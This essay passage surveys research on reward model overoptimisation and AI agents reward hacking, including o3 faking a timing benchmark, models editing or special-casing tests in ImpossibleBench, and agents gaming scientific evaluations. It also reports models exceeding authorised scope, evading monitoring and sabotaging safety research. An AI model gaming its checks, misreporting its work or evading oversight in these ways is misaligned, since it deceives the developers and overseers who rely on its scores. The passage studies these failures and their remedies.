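Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. They studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them as proxies to optimise GPT-3 models. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

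The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully tested it with values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better results. Simple noise can't be the only cause of the decline, because with normally distributed noise the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score.

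*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

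√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K reaches about log M, further optimisation stops helping and may do harm. Beyond that point the developer needs more data, and the amount grows very quickly. Doubling the gain takes four times the logarithm, so by this formula a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

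The formula fitted their experiments very well, but these again used a model in place of people and tested single answers rather than long tasks. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that combining several reward models, or scoring pessimistically when the reward model is uncertain, can reduce the damage.

Over-optimisation has also affected commercial models. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had trained a model for a "Nerdy" personality, using a reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The trained model mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used its answers to train new models.

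### What agents have done to their tests

Agents can change files and run programs, so they have more ways to raise a score than a model that only writes answers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. The program also disabled a function needed for timing, so it seemed to take almost no time.

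METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. But the tasks were also harder and the harness was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

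These figures probably omit some cases. METR searched for hacking by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the runs. When it tried both methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found two cases in common, the model found two more, and inspecting high scores found one that the model had missed.

Confusion about the instructions doesn't explain all of this behaviour. After o3 planned the timing trick, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In another task, METR added instructions such as "Please do not cheat" and ran each version 20 times. According to results reproduced by Rogero, o3 hacked in 80% of runs without an extra instruction and in 70% to 95% with one. People taking METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who cheated in a similar way. They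 also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

The models receive no reward during METR's tests, so their cheating there is not strictly reward hacking. METR thinks they learned to cheat during training, when cheating did raise their reward, and that this behaviour generalised to similar tasks.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to make cheating much easier to identify. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a test might require the answer 3 when the description implies 2. They instructed the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong. A model that passed the altered tests had therefore almost certainly violated the instructions.

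GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models cheated by editing the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Models cheated more often on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

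These percentages show what a model does when it can't pass honestly, so they don't tell us how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. Ordinary research tasks can also lead to cheating, as Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, found in a pilot study. They gave agents the papers, code and data from published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results. The agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, in four ways:

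- They reported results on only a favourable part of the test data.
- They used information from the test data to choose or adjust their models.
- They changed the evaluation program or invented a different metric.
- They wrote the final outputs directly into the code or copied them from earlier runs.

Zhong, Li and colleagues note that this can happen without malicious intent, because many of the original projects lacked clear metrics or a fixed split between training and test data. An agent that has to choose its own evaluation method can easily pick one that makes the model look good.

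Other recent findings are similar. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor, in which a model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro as retrievals of a known answer. He also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over people's instructions as training progressed. In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident had apparently focused mainly on how their evaluation was scored.

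It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero reports conflicting results, with exceptions for some companies' models and one benchmark on which more capable models cheated less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI produced these figures for its own models on a test it built. They are evidence of progress on that kind of task, but they can't show that Astra will stay within its limits everywhere.

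### Effects beyond the test

An agent that cheats on tests may be risky for an airline to use even if it behaves well with customers. According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. An airline that tested such an agent only in short, friendly chats could miss the problem.

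A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Under this method, called inoculation prompting, a model that hacks is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobedience. Rogero reports that nobody understands well why it works and that later research found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences. The method addresses the wider effects of hacking but doesn't fix the faulty test.

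### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to hide the final test. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Read-only access restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from writing code that recognised the tests.

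After their pilot study, Zhong, Li and colleagues gave agents only training and validation data. A separate agent ran the submitted models on hidden test data, and another checked the trajectories for cheating. They tested four agents on 25 tasks and found no cheating. Auditors built on three companies' models also caught every known case from the pilot study, but those cases were severe, so the auditors might miss subtler cheating. The preparation took a lot of human work, including reproducing every published result and having two reviewers check each task.

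Hiding a test also doesn't fix flaws in what it measures. If the airline test still grades its hidden requests only by checking the database, the silent agent will pass them too. Repeated use weakens a hidden test, because a developer who submits fifty versions and keeps the best has selected for a high score on it without seeing it.

Auditing trajectories can catch exploits that the score misses. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that read the trajectories caught 86–89% of cheating on the shorter problems, but only 42–65% on the tasks based on SWE-bench. In one run, an agent cited compatibility with older software to justify following a wrong test, and the auditing model accepted the explanation.

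A detection rate doesn't show what will happen if the developer trains on the audit. In the selection example, an audit that removes a random half of the exploits each round keeps them at 5%, because half of the honest behaviours also survive each round. But if the audit always catches one kind of exploit and always misses another, equally common kind, the first kind disappears and the second spreads. After six rounds, exploits make up 63% of behaviour, a level they would have reached one round earlier without the audit.

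METR similarly warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it rewards the model for hacks the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function instead of penalising the model. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, although Astra still seemed to struggle to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

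Using several metrics makes some exploits harder, since a check of the messages can catch a lie that the database check misses. But if the developer combines the metrics into one reward and trains on it, that reward is another proxy, and an agent can look for behaviour that satisfies every part. Keeping one good metric out of training is more useful. If the training score rises while the other metric falls, as in the selection example, the developer has a clear warning.

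Impossible tasks can detect cheating without a judge, because an honest agent can't pass them. The airline could show its agent a checklist that requires a cancellation the policy forbids. An agent that cancels has put the checklist ahead of the policy. The evaluator needs to confirm that each task really is impossible. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini discarded 8.8% of their one-answer changes to SWE-bench because either the original solution or an empty one still passed. Developers must also never reward an agent for passing these tasks in training, because that would reward only cheating.

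Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An airline could let its agent pass a customer to a colleague, but it should count unnecessary handovers as failures so that the agent can't score well by handing over everyone.

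### Whether a tighter metric would be enough

One might object that all these failures come from bad tests, and that the developer should just write better ones. There is good evidence that better tests help. Hidden tests and separate scoring greatly reduced cheating in the experiments above, and Rogero finds general agreement that hacking falls when tests are harder to exploit. Developers should usually fix a known flaw first.

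But a test that is tight enough for one agent may be loose for another that can find more exploits. Rogero describes agents that looked for leaked answers online, then decoded the answers from a benchmark's source code, and searched for other copies when developers blocked that route. Developers have to anticipate every such route, because an agent can exploit any one they miss.

Making a test stricter can make training worse. Suppose new conditions in the selection example reject some correct work, cutting the honest pass rate from 50% to 25%, but don't catch the exploits. The ratio of exploits to honest behaviour then quadruples each round instead of doubling, so exploits reach 77% of behaviour in three rounds rather than six. Before adding a condition, the developer should check that it rejects a larger share of exploits than of honest work.

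Goodhart's law is arguably too pessimistic, since some proxies still track the goal well when heavily optimised. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the probability of very large differences between the proxy and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

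Suppose that errors in the airline's test can change an agent's score by at most 2 points. The top-scoring agent is then at most 4 points worse than the best one, no matter how many agents the airline tries. Suppose instead that one agent in a thousand exploits a flaw in the test that adds 40 points to its score. An airline that tries 10 agents has only a 1% chance of including such an agent. One that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance, and will probably choose an agent that exploits the flaw. A proxy that has worked for choosing among a few agents may therefore still fail when the airline tries many more.

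Some metrics leave almost no room for large errors because they are very close to the goal itself, such as winning a chess game under enforced rules. For baggage questions, the database check is fairly close to the narrow goal of leaving the records alone. Handling an upset customer well is much harder to score. The airline can check how well its proxy matches the goal by having people review a random sample of runs from each new version. If their verdicts improve along with the score, the airline has no reason to abandon the proxy.

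The eighth clause of the definition is:

> *The airline keeps the requests behind its final score away from anyone who trains or selects agents, and replaces them regularly. For each new version, people review a random sample of complete runs, and nobody uses their verdicts as a training reward. Some requests have no permitted solution, and on these the agent succeeds by saying so or handing the customer over. Unnecessary handovers count as failures. If the score rises and the reviewers' verdicts do not, the airline stops relying on the score until it has found the reason, repaired the test and run it again.*
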